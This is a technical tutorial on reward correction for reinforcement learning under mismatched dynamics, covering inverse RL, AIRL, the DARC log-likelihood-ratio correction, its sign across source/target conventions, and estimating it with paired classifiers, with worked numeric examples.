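# Correcting Learned Rewards for Changed Dynamics with Transition-Likelihood Ratios

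## Why a reward learned in one world can mislead in another

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical score called the reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain demonstrations of the task, and another agent can then train on that reward.

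A learned reward can mislead an agent whose world responds to actions differently from the demonstrator's. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) reports examples of the resulting drop in performance. GAIL-S, a method that imitates the states an expert visits, scored 5974 on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah when expert and learner had the same physics, and 923 when the learner's physics used a higher density. On a one-legged robot, Hopper, higher friction cut the score from 2130 to 810. One family of remedies estimates the ratio of each transition's likelihood in one world to its likelihood in the other, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the reward.

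### The vocabulary, in a maze with a longer wall

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2021) illustrate the terms with a small maze in *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain*. An expert starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom left corner. A wall separates the two, so the expert goes round its free end. The learner gets the same maze with a longer wall.

The *state* s is the agent's situation at one moment, here its position. The *action* a is what the agent does, here a push in some direction. The *transition dynamics* p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. These differ between the two mazes, since a downward push just past the end of the short wall moves the expert down, but from the same spot in the learner's maze it hits a wall. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return*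 is the sum of rewards along a run, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards.

*State-action occupancy*, μ(s, a), is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. A survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, gives the accounting rule that every occupancy must obey:

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · (probability of starting in s) + γ · Σ p(s | s′, a′) μ(s′, a′)

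where the last sum runs over all previous states s′ and actions a′. Time spent in a state has to come from somewhere, and it arrives through the dynamics. Change the dynamics and the same policy has a different occupancy. Worse, the expert's occupancy may be out of reach for every policy in the new world. Dropping the expert's actions and copying only its positions does not always help either: as Kang and colleagues point out, the longer wall blocks the single step between neighbouring positions at the corner, so the learner cannot reproduce even the sequence of positions.

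### How demonstrations mix wishes with physics

Many rewards fit any set of demonstrations. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, narrows the choice by assuming that the demonstrator favours high-reward behaviour but is otherwise as random as possible, so that occasional mistakes do not refute the model. For a trajectory τ, a whole run of states and actions, and leaving the discount aside, the model is

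p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · exp( Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

The first two factors describe the environment, and the last describes the demonstrator. Fitting the model raises the reward along demonstrated trajectories and lowers it along trajectories that are likely under the current reward, until the two adjustments cancel out.

Suppose two routes lead around the wall, a short one with total reward 2 and a long one with total reward 1. If both always work, the short route should appear e²/e¹ ≈ 2.72 times as often as the long one. If the floor is slippery and the short route succeeds only half the time, the odds of seeing a successful short run rather than a long one drop to 1.36 to 1. An observer who assumes the floor isn't slippery takes the logarithm of these odds and infers that the demonstrator prefers the short route by only 0.31, when the true difference in reward is 1. The missing 0.69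 is log 2, the effect of halving the short route's success rate. If a wall blocks the short route completely, that route never appears in the data, however much the demonstrator would have preferred it.

The formula is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why with a shortcut that leads half the time to a state worth 1 and half the time to a state worth −100. Without discounting, the formula makes reaching the good state e¹⁰¹ times as probable as reaching the bad one, though no agent can change the even odds. Ziebart's later version, maximum *causal* entropy, avoids this by applying the exponential to the expected consequences of each action and leaving the environment's transition probabilities unchanged.

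A second kind of mixing occurs even when transitions are deterministic. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. This is called *shaping*. Along a run, the added terms cancel in neighbouring pairs, leaving only a term that depends on the starting state. A learner therefore cannot tell a reward from its shaped versions using only demonstrations of the best behaviour in one world.

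A shaped reward that produces the best policy under one set of dynamics can produce a bad one when the dynamics change. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) gives an example with three states. From state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B. The true reward is +1 for returning to S from A and −1 for returning from B, so the best policy loops through A forever. A shaped reward of +1 for a, −1 for b and 0 for returning to S produces the same policy. If the actions' effects are then swapped, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, an agent that trains on the shaped reward under the new dynamics still chooses a. It gets +1 per loop under the shaped reward but −1 under the true one. A reward attached to the *states* A and B would have led it to choose b.

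### Adversarial reward learning

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), is meant to recover a reward of that safer kind. It trains a policy against a *discriminator*, a classifier D that outputs the probability that a step came from the demonstrations and not from the learner. AIRL gives the discriminator a particular form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / ( exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s) )

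Here π is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities are known, and f is the part to learn. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy and collect trajectories.
2. Train D to separate demonstrations from those trajectories.
3. Set the reward to the discriminator's logit, log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

A step with D = 0.8 earns log 4 ≈ 1.39, and a step with D = 0.5 earns nothing. Substituting the form of D turns the logit into f − log π(a | s), which is the learned reward plus a bonus for randomness. (The background section of Fu and colleagues' paper prints this reward with its sign reversed, and Kang and colleagues repeat the reversal. The algorithm listing and appendix of the AIRL paper have it right.)

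When training succeeds, the learner behaves like the expert, D equals one half everywhere, and f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. That quantity is the expert's *advantage*, a measure of how good each action is compared with the state's overall value. It is a poor thing to carry to a new world, because it grades actions by where they led in the old one. Fu and colleagues therefore split f in two:

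f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term h is meant to absorb the shaping, and the user keeps only g as the reward. In a deterministic world the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of being in state s. The learned expression has the same form, with g in place of r and h in place of V, so g can recover the true reward and h the value, each up to a constant.

That matching requires the true reward to depend on the state alone. Gleave and Toyer's version of the proof also requires deterministic dynamics, training that reaches the global optimum, and a property called *decomposability*. Two states are linked if some state can reach either of them in one step, and a world is decomposable if chains of these links connect every pair of states. An ordinary grid is not decomposable. If its squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes colour, so black squares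 never link to white ones. Adding a "stay" action makes the grid decomposable. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard simulated robots and Atari games are decomposable.

Decomposability is also not enough to identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a world with a single action in which every transition is possible. This world is decomposable, but the agent has no choices, so watching it reveals nothing about the reward. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose replacing decomposability with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix averaged over the expert's actions. Their counterexample has two states that the agent can never leave and a middle state that leads to each of the three states with probability one third. The counterexample works if those transitions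 are random regardless of what the agent does. But if the expert instead chooses equally often among three deterministic actions, one leading to each state, the reward is still identifiable by Gleave and Toyer's theorem. The averaged matrix is the same in both cases, so the rank condition looks like a doubtful replacement.

Randomness in the world is the more practical worry. In *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the existing theory stops applying in stochastic environments and that performance drops there. They instead build an estimated transition model into the shaping term. A learned reward that nearly explains the experts' behavior can also mislead in a new world. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs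 a case with two experts, each in a different world, who together satisfy the paper's condition for identifying the reward. Both experts are nearly optimal under the learned reward, but a policy trained on it in a third world still falls about 4.81 short of the best achievable true return.

The state-only restriction also has drawbacks. Fu and colleagues prove that a reward which survives *every* change of dynamics must be state-only, so the guarantee does not cover a task whose true reward penalizes effort. On plain imitation of Half-Cheetah, without transfer, their state-only version scored 891.9, against 1839.8 for the version that also uses actions. The restriction did help with transfer. On a four-legged robot with two legs disabled, the state-only version scored 130.3, far below the 315.5 from training on the true reward, but the alternatives failed to move forward at all.

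### Two worlds and their names

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) distinguishes its problem from AIRL's by noting that AIRL trains in the demonstrator's environment and encounters the new dynamics only afterwards. This is a problem if the demonstrator's environment involves a real robot that training would wear out. Kang and colleagues want the learner to train in a simulator from the start, using demonstrations from the real world. When AIRL is trained this way in their maze, the agent lingers at the corner of the wall.

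Kang and colleagues adopt their classifiers from *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020), which assumes a known reward and uses no demonstrations. The agent in that paper practises in a world where experience is easy to collect, then must perform in one where it is hard to collect. Eysenbach and colleagues call the world where the learner practises the "source", while Kang and colleagues call it the "target". *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms as Kang and colleagues do.

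The *target* is the world where the policy must ultimately perform well, with dynamics p_target. The *source* is the other world, with dynamics p_source, which supplies demonstrations or easily gathered practice. The *practice world* is the one of these two where the learner gathers its own experience. The *reference world* is the one whose transition probabilities that experience is meant to match.

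| Work | Source | Target | Practice world | Reference world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues | Simulator or practice facility | World of deployment | Source | Target |
| Kang and colleagues | Demonstrator's real world | Learner's simulator | Target | Source |
| Liu and colleagues | World of the demonstrations | Learner's environment | Target | Source |

"Match" needs a measure, and the usual one is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. For distributions q and p it is the average, over outcomes drawn from q, of log(q/p). Say a push past the corner succeeds with probability 0.9 in the practice world, q, and 0.5 in the reference world, p. Then

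KL(q ‖ p) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

KL(q ‖ p) is zero only when the distributions agree. Swapping them, so that the average is over p, changes the value to 0.51. If p gives zero probability to something that can happen under q, KL(q ‖ p) is infinite. Eysenbach and colleagues take q to be the distribution of the learner's practice trajectories, and p to be the distribution given by the maximum-entropy trajectory formula with the target's dynamics. Burnwal and colleagues also describe adversarial imitation as reducing a KL divergence, in this case between the learner's occupancy and the expert's, with the discriminator's logit estimating the log-ratio between the two.

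### What the methods need and what they assume

The methods use up to three kinds of data. The first is demonstrations, which are needed unless someone supplies the reward. Fu and colleagues used 50 per task in their imitation benchmarks. The second is transitions (s, a, s′) from the practice world, which are plentiful because the learner produces them as it trains. The third is transitions from the reference world, which are usually scarce. Kang and colleagues ran their learner in the demonstrator's world once for every 30 simulator runs in the maze task, and once for every 100 in the robot tasks.

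The shared assumption is that the two worlds have the same states, actions, starting distribution and true reward, and differ only in their dynamics. A worn joint, a low battery, a slicker floor or a heavier load can all fit that description. A robot with a different set of limbs does not, and Burnwal and colleagues put that case in a separate class. The derivations depend on every part of the assumption. If the starting distributions match, both trajectory distributions contain the same factor p(s₀), which cancels in their ratio. If they differ, the ratio partly reflects where the runs began. A difference in true reward is harder to notice, since classifiers that compare only transitions can detect a longer wall but cannot detect that the goal behind it has moved.

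## Deriving the correction and choosing its sign

When two environments differ only in their dynamics, a learner's trajectories in one can differ from the desired trajectories in the other because the policy chooses different actions or because the same actions lead to different next states. The KL divergence between the two trajectory distributions has a separate term for each cause, and the term for the difference in dynamics is the reward correction.

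### From a divergence to a reward term

Eysenbach and colleagues wrote the derivation for practice in the source world, but it holds for any practice world and reference world. A learner with policy π produces a run τ with probability

q(τ) = p(s₀) · ∏ p_practice(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ)

The desired runs follow the maximum-entropy formula with the reference world's dynamics:

p(τ) = (1/Z) · p(s₀) · ∏ p_reference(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · exp( Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) )

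Here Z, the *partition function*, is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The learner tries to minimize KL(q ‖ p), the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over its own runs. This order of q and p is practical because an average over q needs only runs that the learner can generate, whereas KL(p ‖ q) would need samples of the desired behaviour, which nobody has yet.

Logarithms turn the products into sums:

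log q(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log p_practice + Σ log π

log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log p_reference + Σ r − log Z

Subtract the second line from the first. The starting-state terms cancel, which leaves

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ Σ ( log p_practice − log p_reference + log π − r ) ] + log Z

No choice of policy affects log Z, so the learner can ignore it. (Eysenbach and colleagues describe this constant as the partition function and as independent of the dynamics. It is the partition function's logarithm, and it does depend on the reference dynamics, but neither slip affects the result.) Minimizing the divergence is then the same as maximizing

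E_q[ Σ ( r − log π + log p_reference − log p_practice ) ]

The first term is the reward. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a bonus for randomness. The last two terms are the reward correction.

When the two worlds have the same dynamics, the correction is zero, leaving ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The trajectory formula is falsely optimistic because it treats the agent as if it could choose the outcomes of random transitions. The learner avoids this optimism when the dynamics match, because q keeps the true transition probabilities of the world where the learner acts. When the dynamics differ, some of the optimism returns, as an example below shows.

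The derivation also covers a changed sensor. Eysenbach and colleagues show that if the state consists of an underlying situation and an observation of it, the log-ratio is the sum of a term for how the situation evolves and a term for how the sensor measures it.

### The sign in each arrangement

The correction adds log p_reference(s′ | s, a) − log p_practice(s′ | s, a) to the reward at every step. This lowers the reward for transitions that are more likely in the practice world than in the reference world, and raises it for those that are less likely.

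Eysenbach and colleagues use the source as the practice world, so their correction is log p_target − log p_source. Kang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use the target, so theirs is log p_source − log p_target. Anyone who copies the formula from one kind of paper to the other by matching the source and target subscripts will get the sign wrong.

That would badly mislead the learner in Kang and colleagues' maze. When the learner pushes down just past the end of the demonstrator's short wall, its own longer wall keeps it in place. Under the demonstrator's dynamics that outcome has probability zero, so the correct term is log 0 − log 1, or minus infinity, which penalizes pushing. With the subscripts from Eysenbach and colleagues, the term is *plus* infinity. An estimated ratio would be finite, but the learner would still get a large bonus for pushing against the wall at the corner.

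In the ordinary case, the same outcomes are possible in both worlds but have different probabilities. Suppose the learner has two actions to choose from. Action A is a risky push that succeeds with probability 0.9 in the source and 0.5 in the target. It earns 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it slips. Action B is a safe detour that earns 6 in both worlds. A is worth 9 on average in the source but only 5 in the target, so the learner should learn to choose B.

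| | Practise in source, match target | Practise in target, match source |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | log p_target − log p_source | log p_source − log p_target |
| When A succeeds | −0.588 | +0.588 |
| When A slips | +1.609 | −1.609 |
| Average correction for A in practice | −0.368 | −0.511 |
| Average reward for A in practice | 9 | 5 |
| Corrected score for A | 8.63 | 4.49 |
| Corrected score for B | 6 | 6 |

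A learner that practises in the target makes the right choice here with or without the correction, because it learns from its own experience what A is worth. If the reward is known and correct, this learner needs no correction. The correction is useful there only when the learner is trying to reproduce the demonstrator's runs or recover the reward from them.

### Why the average correction is never positive

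Every entry for a single outcome changes sign between the two columns, yet both averages are negative. This holds in general. For any state and action, the average of the correction over practice outcomes is

E_practice[ log( p_reference / p_practice ) ] = −KL( p_practice ‖ p_reference )

and a KL divergence is never negative. The proof needs only the fact that log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Put the ratio p_reference / p_practice in place of x and average over practice outcomes. The average of the ratio is the sum of p_practice · (p_reference / p_practice), which is the total reference probability of everything that can happen in practice. That total is at most 1, so the average logarithm is at most 0. It equals 0 only when the two worlds agree about the action.

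The learner therefore cannot raise its average reward by seeking the +1.609 that it receives for a slip in the source. It can choose only its actions, and slips are rare enough in the source that the losses on successes outweigh the gains. If the sign were reversed, the average correction would be the divergence instead of its negative. A would then score 9.37, and the correction would reward the learner most where the two worlds differ most.

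Penalising every difference in dynamics also penalises the helpful ones. Suppose an action C gives a reward of 10 on success, like A, but succeeds half the time in the source and nine times in ten in the target. Its average reward in the target is 9, far more than B's. A learner trained in the source gets an average reward of 5 from C, subtracts 0.51 and picks B. A larger coefficient on the correction would only lower C's corrected reward further.

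### The equivalent constraint

Eysenbach and colleagues also state the objective as a constrained problem. The learner maximizes the uncorrected reward plus entropy in the practice world, but only among policies that satisfy

E_practice[ Σ KL( p_practice ‖ p_reference ) ] ≤ ε

They describe these as the policies that do not exploit the difference in dynamics. Other methods keep a learner close to an earlier policy by adding the logarithm of that policy's action probabilities to the reward. With this correction, the learner may take unfamiliar actions as long as their consequences are similar in both worlds.

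Eysenbach and colleagues derive the equivalence from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for an optimum under constraints. A shorter argument shows why the corrected policy solves the constrained problem. Let J be a policy's reward plus entropy in the practice environment and K its total divergence, so that the corrected objective is J − K. Let the best policy under that objective have values J* and K*, and set the divergence limit ε to K*. Any other policy satisfies J − K ≤ J* − K*, so J ≤ J* + (K − K*). If that policy stays within the limit, K − K* is at most zero, so J cannot exceed J*.

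The argument also shows that the corrected policy's divergence determines ε, so the user cannot choose it, and it may be larger than the user would have allowed. Without the entropy bonus, the corrected learner in the example always picks A, so ε is 0.368. A then counts as a policy that does not exploit the dynamics, even though it looks attractive only because it succeeds more often during practice than it will in the target.

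### What the correction measures

The corrected score of 8.63 leaves A well ahead of B. When the entropy bonus is included, a maximum-entropy learner picks A 95.3% of the time without the correction and 93.3% with it. The same learner trained in the target would pick A 27% of the time.

Moving from the source to the target lowers action A's average reward by four points, while the correction subtracts about a tenth of that. The correction measures how surprising the source outcomes would be in the target, and it does not depend on the payoffs of 10 and 0. It is measured in *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Eysenbach and colleagues interpret the correction in terms of data compression. If a code is designed for the target's transitions, the negative of the correction is the extra length needed to store a transition from the source. For action A, this extra length averages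 0.37 nats, or about 0.53 bits.

It would be natural to hope that the corrected return is at least a cautious estimate of the return in the target. It isn't, since 8.63 is more than 5. What Eysenbach and colleagues prove is that it never exceeds a different quantity,

log E_target[ exp( Σ r ) ]

This measure is *risk-seeking* because the exponential gives good outcomes far more weight than bad ones. For action A it equals log(0.5 · e¹⁰ + 0.5 · e⁰) ≈ 9.31, so an even chance of 10 or 0 counts almost as much as a certain 10. A beats B by this measure even in the target, and closing the gap between 8.63 and 9.31 would not help the learner choose well.

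The optimism comes from the practice world's success rate. If A succeeded half the time in practice, as it does in the target, its corrected score would be an accurate 5. At a success rate of 0.9, the score is 8.63. If A always succeeded in practice, the score would be 10 − log 2 ≈ 9.31, the full risk-seeking value. The score rises with the practice success rate because the average reward rises faster than the divergence.

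### Units and the size of the coefficient

Increasing the correction coefficient η, which multiplies the correction, can reverse the choice. Action A scores 9 − 0.368η, which falls below 6 once η exceeds 3/0.368, or about 8.2. A's score reaches its true value of 5 when η is about 10.9.

Neither number carries over to other tasks, or even to other actions in the same task. If the two success rates stay the same, an action with a prize of 1 loses 0.4 in expected reward when it moves to the target, and an action with a prize of 100 loses 40. Both actions have a divergence of 0.368, so no single coefficient can convert the divergence into the right loss for both.

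The scale of the reward matters just as much. Suppose the payoffs in the running example are written in tens, so that A earns 1 or 0 and B earns 0.6. The task and the best policy in each world stay the same. But A's corrected score is now 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53, so with a coefficient of 1 the learner chooses B. Under the risk-seeking measure, A scores 0.62, so a learner maximizing that measure would still choose A. This fits Eysenbach and colleagues' suggestion that maximizing the lower bound may avoid risk-seeking behaviour that maximizing the measure itself would induce.

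The maximum-entropy formula implies a natural scale for reward. Under this formula, a run whose total reward is one unit higher is e times as likely, other things being equal, so reward is a logarithm of relative probability. The log-ratio is also a logarithm of relative probability, so the two can sensibly be added. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits its reward to how often the demonstrator does each thing, so its reward is in nats, provided the formula is used exactly as above. A hand-written reward has no link to frequencies. Its designer may have used metres, points or dollars, and multiplying it by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correction a hundred times less important.

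A *temperature* α makes the conversion explicit. Dividing the reward by α in the exponential gives exp( Σ r/α ), where a higher temperature means that differences in reward matter less. Repeating the derivation and multiplying the result by α gives the objective

E_q[ Σ ( r − α log π + α · ( log p_reference − log p_practice ) ) ]

The temperature α therefore multiplies both the correction and the entropy bonus. At temperature 1, α drops out of the formula and the coefficient of the correction is 1. Raising that coefficient to 8.2 without changing the entropy bonus no longer minimizes the original divergence, though the constrained form still applies with a smaller or equal ε. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the coefficient could vary with how much the policy is currently exploiting the difference in dynamics, but they leave this to future work.

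The learner can make the wrong choice even when the reward is in the right units. If the 10 and the 6 had come from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning at temperature 1, the arithmetic would be the same and the learner would still choose A.

Experiments with a related penalty provide some evidence on scale. In *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023) penalize a policy when its runs in the source drift away from a few runs recorded in the target. They found that the penalty works best when it has the same scale as the main objective, so they recommend a coefficient near 1 together with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm that normalizes its estimates of how good each action is. When the coefficient was too small, the agent behaved roughly as it would with no penalty.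 On one simulated four-legged robot, a coefficient of 5 did worse than no penalty. Normalization does not fix a badly scaled log-ratio that is already part of the reward, because it rescales the reward and the correction together.

Daoudi and colleagues tested the log-ratio correction, and on two tasks it did worse than training in the source without it. On a pendulum with altered gravity, the average return was −3511 with the correction and −1964 without. On the four-legged robot, whose source simulator had a simplified motor model, it was 3.2 with the correction and 8.9 without. They suspect that the method can handle sharp local differences, such as a broken joint, but does poorly when the source and target dynamics differ slightly everywhere. This could happen if every action then received a similar penalty, because the correction would do little to separate good actions from bad. But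 they tuned only the noise added to the classifiers' training data, not the coefficient, so the results don't show whether a different coefficient would have helped.

### Testing the sign before using a formula

Two quick tests catch many mistakes. The correction should be zero when the worlds have the same dynamics, and strongly negative for a practice transition that is impossible in the reference world. Only the second test catches a reversed sign.

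Some errors pass both. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, practise in the source and define the correction properly in their main text, as log p_target − log p_source. The appendix of the preprint then expresses it through the outputs of two classifiers, which estimate the probability that a transition, or a state and action alone, came from the target. The correct expression is

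log p(target | s, a, s′) − log p(target | s, a) − log p(source | s, a, s′) + log p(source | s, a)

The appendix prints the last two terms with the opposite signs:

log p(target | s, a, s′) − log p(target | s, a) + log p(source | s, a, s′) − log p(source | s, a)

If the two environments have the same dynamics, the next state doesn't help the classifiers distinguish them, so each pair of terms cancels and the printed formula correctly gives zero. If a transition is impossible in the target, the formula's first term is minus infinity and no other term offsets it, so the correction is minus infinity, which is also correct.

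Swapping the source and target worlds changes the sign of a log-ratio, but the printed formula stays the same because it treats the two identically. With equal amounts of data from each world for a given state and action, the formula reduces to log 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "target" given the whole transition. This is never positive, so the formula penalizes any transition that is more likely to have come from one world than the other, including those more likely to have come from the target.

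| Formula, for action A practised in the source | Success | Slip | Average | Average of the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −0.588 | +1.609 | −0.368 | 1 |
| Sign reversed | +0.588 | −1.609 | +0.368 | 1.64 |
| As printed in the appendix of Guo and colleagues | −0.085 | −0.588 | −0.135 | 0.88 |

The last column provides a further test. The exponential of the correction is the likelihood ratio, so its average over practice outcomes must be 1 if practice can produce every outcome that the reference world can. Both faulty formulas fail this test. The check is easiest on a small example with known probabilities, because a few rare transitions can dominate the average when the ratios are estimated.

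Guo and colleagues also use the exponential as an importance weight. For action A, the correct weights are 0.56 for a success and 5 for a slip. Slips should count for more because the target produces more of them, but the printed formula gives 0.92 and 0.56, which makes them count for less. The lines above the formula in the appendix are correct, but the classifier losses below it contain another misprint. They label the data from both worlds as "target", so a classifier that always predicted "target" would minimize them. These errors look more like careless typesetting than a faulty program, but a reader who implements the formula as printed will get the wrong correction.

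## Estimating the ratio with two classifiers

The examples so far have used known success rates, but for a real robot, p_target(s′ | s, a) is unknown. One option is to learn a model of each world and divide one model's probabilities by the other's, but this requires predicting every coordinate of the next state to obtain a single number. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train classifiers to distinguish the two worlds' transitions and compute the ratio from the classifiers' outputs, a method they call DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers).

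In 2007, before this idea was used in reinforcement learning, Bickel and colleagues used a classifier to correct for training data distributed differently from the test data. If two datasets are equally large and a well-fitted classifier gives an example an 80% chance of coming from the first, then such examples are four times as common in the first as in the second. One classifier is enough for that problem, but the reward correction needs a second because it compares how likely a next state is *given* the state and action, and the datasets may also differ in how often they contain that state and action.

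### From Bayes' rule to a difference of logits

Pool the transitions from both worlds and label each with its origin. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a transition came from the target:

p(target | s, a, s′) = p_target(s′ | s, a) · p(s, a | target) · p(target) / p(s, a, s′)

Here p(s, a | target) is the frequency of the state and action in the target data, and p(target) is the target's share of the pool. The same formula holds for the source. Dividing one by the other cancels p(s, a, s′):

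p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′) = [ p_target(s′ | s, a) / p_source(s′ | s, a) ] · [ p(s, a | target) p(target) / ( p(s, a | source) p(source) ) ]

The first bracket is the wanted ratio. The second, by Bayes' rule again, equals p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a), the odds for someone who sees only the state and action. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a) = logit(s, a, s′) − logit(s, a)

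where each logit is the logarithm of the odds of "target". The transition classifier supplies the first logit and the state-action classifier supplies the second. The positive class should be the reference world, which is the target in DARC and the source for Liu and colleagues.

### The losses and the training loop

Write q(s, a, s′) and q(s, a) for the two classifiers' estimates of the probability of "target". Each classifier minimizes a cross-entropy loss:

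L_transition = −E_target[ log q(s, a, s′) ] − E_source[ log(1 − q(s, a, s′)) ]

L_state-action = −E_target[ log q(s, a) ] − E_source[ log(1 − q(s, a)) ]

Suppose the pool contains a transition n times from the target and m times from the source. Those copies contribute −n log q − m log(1 − q) to the total loss. This contribution is lowest at q = n/(n + m), the share of copies from the target, whose logit is log(n/m).

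DARC repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy in the source and store the transitions.
2. Occasionally run it in the target and store those transitions separately.
3. Draw a batch from each store and update both classifiers.
4. Add the difference of logits to the reward of the source transitions.
5. Improve the policy on the source transitions with a maximum-entropy reinforcement learning algorithm.

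In most of their experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues took one step in the target for every ten in the source. They also omitted the correction for the first 100,000 steps or more, which made training slightly more stable. Liu and colleagues have no access to the demonstrator's environment, so their source data stay fixed at 40 expert trajectories while the target data come from the current policy.

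Later methods use this pair of classifiers too. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains them with the same kind of losses and uses their gradient to steer a generative model of trajectories towards the target's dynamics.

### A check with counts

Suppose the source data contain 900 tries of action A, the risky push, and the target data 100, with successes at exactly the known rates of 0.9 and 0.5. Perfectly fitted classifiers would then give these logits:

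| Outcome of A | Source count | Target count | Transition logit | State-action logit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 810 | 50 | log(50/810) = −2.785 | log(100/900) = −2.197 | −0.588 |
| Slip | 90 | 50 | log(50/90) = −0.588 | log(100/900) = −2.197 | +1.609 |

The differences match the corrections calculated from the known probabilities. (The −0.588 in the slip row's transition column is a coincidence of the numbers.)

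Without the second classifier, the learner would use the transition logits unadjusted. Both are negative, so a slip would lower the reward even though slips are five times as likely in the target. Comparing actions is a larger problem. Suppose each dataset has 1,000 transitions, all either A or the safe detour B, with 100 B transitions in the source and 900 in the target. B works identically in both worlds, so its correction should be zero, but its transition logit is log(900/100), a bonus of 2.197. A then scores 6.43 and B scores 8.20.

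B is the right choice, but the learner picks it only because it is rarer in the source data. If A made up 100 of the source transitions and 900 of the target transitions, A would score 10.83 and B 3.80. A correction with this flaw penalizes whatever the learner does more often in the source data than in the target data, and the penalty moves to a different action as soon as the learner's behavior changes.

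Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by removing the state-action classifier from DARC. The reduced method did considerably worse on a simulated robot arm with one joint that ignores commands in the target environment, and they report the same conclusion for the other three robot tasks. The evidence is learning curves from three random seeds per task, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

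### Why the classifiers need the action

Mutual Alignment Transfer Learning (MATL), which Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced in 2017, also rewards a learner for transitions that a classifier cannot identify as source or target, but its classifier does not take the action as input. To show how this hurts performance, Eysenbach and colleagues built a gridworld in which "up" and "down" swap their effects in one square of the target. They collected data with a uniformly random policy. DARC solved the task in 80% of trials and MATL in none.

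The reason is a short calculation. A classifier that sees only s and s′ can at best estimate the ratio of

p(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

in the two worlds. If the policy picks each of four directions a quarter of the time, the agent leaves the special square upwards a quarter of the time in both worlds, once through "up" and once through "down". The ratio is 1 and the correction is 0. Given the action, the difference could not be larger, because "up" always leads up in the source and never does in the target.

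The gridworld is a deliberately chosen worst case. If the policy preferred "up", the frequencies of s′ would differ and MATL's classifier would detect the difference. But its output would still depend on the policy as well as the dynamics, so it would distinguish two worlds with identical dynamics whenever the datasets came from different policies.

### Batches and the class prior

The two datasets can differ greatly in size. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark with 200 source transitions for every target transition. If DARC drew its batches of 128 at random from the combined data, just over half of them would contain no target transitions. Drawing equal numbers from both datasets avoids this.

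Equal batches change the class prior, p(target)/p(source), but the prior appears in both logits and cancels in the difference. In the counts example, weighting the datasets equally makes the state-action logit for A zero and the transition logits −0.588 and +1.609, so the differences are unchanged. The cancellation requires training both classifiers on the same mixture. If one were trained on equal batches and the other on the raw nine-to-one data, every correction would be off by 2.197. This constant error matters when episodes vary in length, because it rewards the agent for prolonging them or ending them early.

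A method with a single classifier has to remove the prior explicitly. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Yang and Xu, 2026) does this by multiplying the odds D/(1 − D) by (1 − A)/A, where D is the classifier's output and A is the fraction of examples from the target.

### Network design

DARC and the method of Liu and colleagues both use small networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. Eysenbach and colleagues add a *residual* form. The state-action network outputs f(s, a), and the transition classifier's logit is f(s, a) + g(s, a, s′), where g is a second network. Subtracting the first logit from the second leaves g as the correction. Unlike with two unrelated networks, errors in f cancel, and where g has learned nothing and its output stays near zero, the correction does too.

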